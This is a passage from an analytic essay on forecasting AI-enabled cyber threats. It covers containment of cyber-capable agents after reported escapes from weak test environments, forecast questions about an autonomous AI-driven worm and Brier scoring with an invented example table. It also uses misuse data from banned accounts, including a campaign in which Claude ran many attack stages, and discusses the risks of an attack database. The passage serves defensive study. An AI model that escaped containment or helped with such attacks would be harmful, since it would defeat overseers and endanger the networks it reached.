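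Containment matters more than price. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) responded to that year's escapes from weak test environments. Its 420 signatories want organisations that test cyber-capable models to disconnect them from the internet by default. Zhuo and colleagues similarly propose restricting offensive agents to audited cyber ranges.

Running an agent without internet access changes some experiments. An isolated copy of the Illinois group's agent, for example, could not search the web for information about published flaws, as the original could. Testers can supply saved copies of the relevant public pages, but they should record the change because it may make the task easier or harder.

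### From a paper to a forecast

A paper becomes useful for forecasting when somebody turns it into a question with a definite answer. The question should specify the event, the deadline, the minimum result and the evidence that will settle it. The worm preprint could lead to these two:

1. By 2 June 2027, will researchers who did not work on the preprint report a test in which an AI-driven worm, without human help, spreads to at least half of a network of 20 or more machines?
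2. By 31 December 2027, will a national cybersecurity agency document an AI-driven worm that devised its own attacks and infected at least ten organisations?

The first question tests whether the result is reliable, and the second tests whether it gave warning of a real threat. They need separate probabilities because criminals may never copy a sound experiment. A "no" on the first could also mean nobody tried to replicate the result, so the tracker should note failed attempts.

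Forecasters should write down their probabilities before they see the results of any reruns. They also need to keep the original wording, because loosening a definition is tempting after a near miss.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a common way to measure the accuracy of probabilities. For each question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

*Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²*

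A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster who answers 30 percent to the second worm question scores 0.09 (0.3²) if no such worm appears and 0.49 (0.7²) if one does. The penalty for being wrong grows quickly with confidence, so a forecaster who answered 5 percent would score about 0.90 if the worm appeared.

This score can test whether attack papers help forecasters. One group of forecasters would see only benchmark results, while a similar group would also see the coded papers. In an invented example, the groups answer five questions:

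| Question | Benchmarks only | Benchmarks and papers | Did it happen? | Score, benchmarks only | Score with papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| B | 50% | 70% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C | 20% | 40% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| D | 60% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| E | 10% | 30% | No | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The papers raised the probability on all five questions, which improved three forecasts and worsened two. Accuracy improved on average, but five questions are far too few to rule out luck. If the differences between the groups kept the same size and spread, the improvement would reach two standard errors only after about 20 questions. A tracker would need more than that, because one powerful new model could settle several questions at once.

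The questions should also include events that no paper suggests are close. Otherwise, a group could score well in a period of fast progress just by believing every paper.

### What could serve as outcome data

Forecasts about real attacks need evidence from outside the laboratory. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) provide the most detailed data so far in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations.

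About 69 percent of users had Claude help them prepare for attacks by developing tools or other capabilities. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others in a network. *Incalmo* had demonstrated that ability in January 2025. Forecasters could start from the 6.5 percent figure when estimating how quickly such use will grow.

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score based on the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score measures how worrying a case is, so it does not show how many attacks succeeded.

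Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from those Anthropic had banned because they had enough detail to classify. The sample is not random even among banned accounts, and it excludes attackers who avoided detection. A forecast based on the next edition of this study should therefore count only a large change and specify how the question resolves if Anthropic changes its selection rules.

Standard categories can also miss the feature that matters most. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum risk score but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It differed from them because Claude carried out many stages of the operation in sequence. ATT&CK has no category for that, so counting techniques would not resolve a forecast about autonomy.

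Records from one company don't cover models that attackers run themselves. The worm uses an open-weight model on its victims' computers, so it would never appear among banned accounts. Forecasters would depend on government agencies, security companies and victims for information about such attacks. The open letter proposes an international body to record containment failures and eventually publish them, which would add evidence about accidents during testing.

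### What only laboratories can do

Months before releasing a model, a laboratory can use it to rerun a published attack, with the safeguards off and a large budget. If an attack that once needed a specialised scaffold now works with ordinary tools, the laboratory can strengthen its safeguards before release. It can also search its misuse records for signs that customers are already trying similar attacks.

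These advantages help others little if the laboratory keeps the results private. It could publish in advance which attacks it will rerun and what result would lead it to act, then report whether that happened. Anthropic and OpenAI's help with ExploitGym shows that developers can also give academics access to restricted models and let the academics define success.

Outsiders can classify the whole literature, test open-weight models and publish forecasts without a commercial interest in the answer. They are also better placed than any single laboratory to compare developers. But they often have to wait for access to the strongest models, and safety filters may block their tests. Government institutes such as AISI have some of the advantages of both outsiders and laboratories, because developers give them early access and they can publish at least part of what they find.

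Scores for forecasters who work at laboratories should be reported separately. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's results may predict the next public benchmark score very well without learning anything from attack papers.

### How the signal could weaken

Academic papers will give less warning if developers restrict access to their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anyone tracking the literature therefore has to follow developers' reports as well as papers, and record which results outsiders have checked.

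Restrictions on publication also keep the most dangerous findings out of view. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on cryptography that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found, after telling the US government about them. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but the companies did not announce a pause in the statement.

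Such secrecy is reasonable while systems remain exposed. But if researchers publish less as attacks become more serious, progress could appear to have slowed when it has not. A tracker should record each announcement as evidence that something exists, leave unknown fields blank and set a date to ask again. Developers could help by depositing sealed records with a trusted body and committing to a release date, as Anthropic partly did with the fingerprints of its unreleased exploits.

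AI-written papers may produce more results than people can check. Arizona State University's *When hackers are no longer human* describes plans for SynSec, a security conference scheduled for 22 and 23 October 2026. Papers in its main track had to list an AI as first author. AI reviewers would judge them, and a separate human committee would review the same papers for comparison.

If AI makes papers easy to produce, the number published will become a worse measure of progress. Forecasters and laboratories could give more weight to results with usable code, complete records of the runs and independent confirmation. SynSec's rules may help because they required authors to document what the AI did and what people contributed. The organisers also planned to publish the AI reviewers' reasoning, which would help others judge whether AI can screen security papers reliably.

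### The costs and risks of tracking

A small team could do the routine work. At three minutes each, screening 240 papers a month would take 12 hours. If ten of them deserved full coding and two people spent two hours each on every one, that would add 40 hours. These are guesses, and reruns could easily take more work than everything else because somebody has to rebuild the target, contain the agent and read the records.

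A good database could also help attackers, who could sort attacks by success rate, price and available code to find what works. The public version should therefore give only tasks, dates and results, while vetted researchers get access to code and set-ups. When a rerun shows that an attack works against software still in use, the database's operators should tell the maintainers and give them time to release a fix before publishing.
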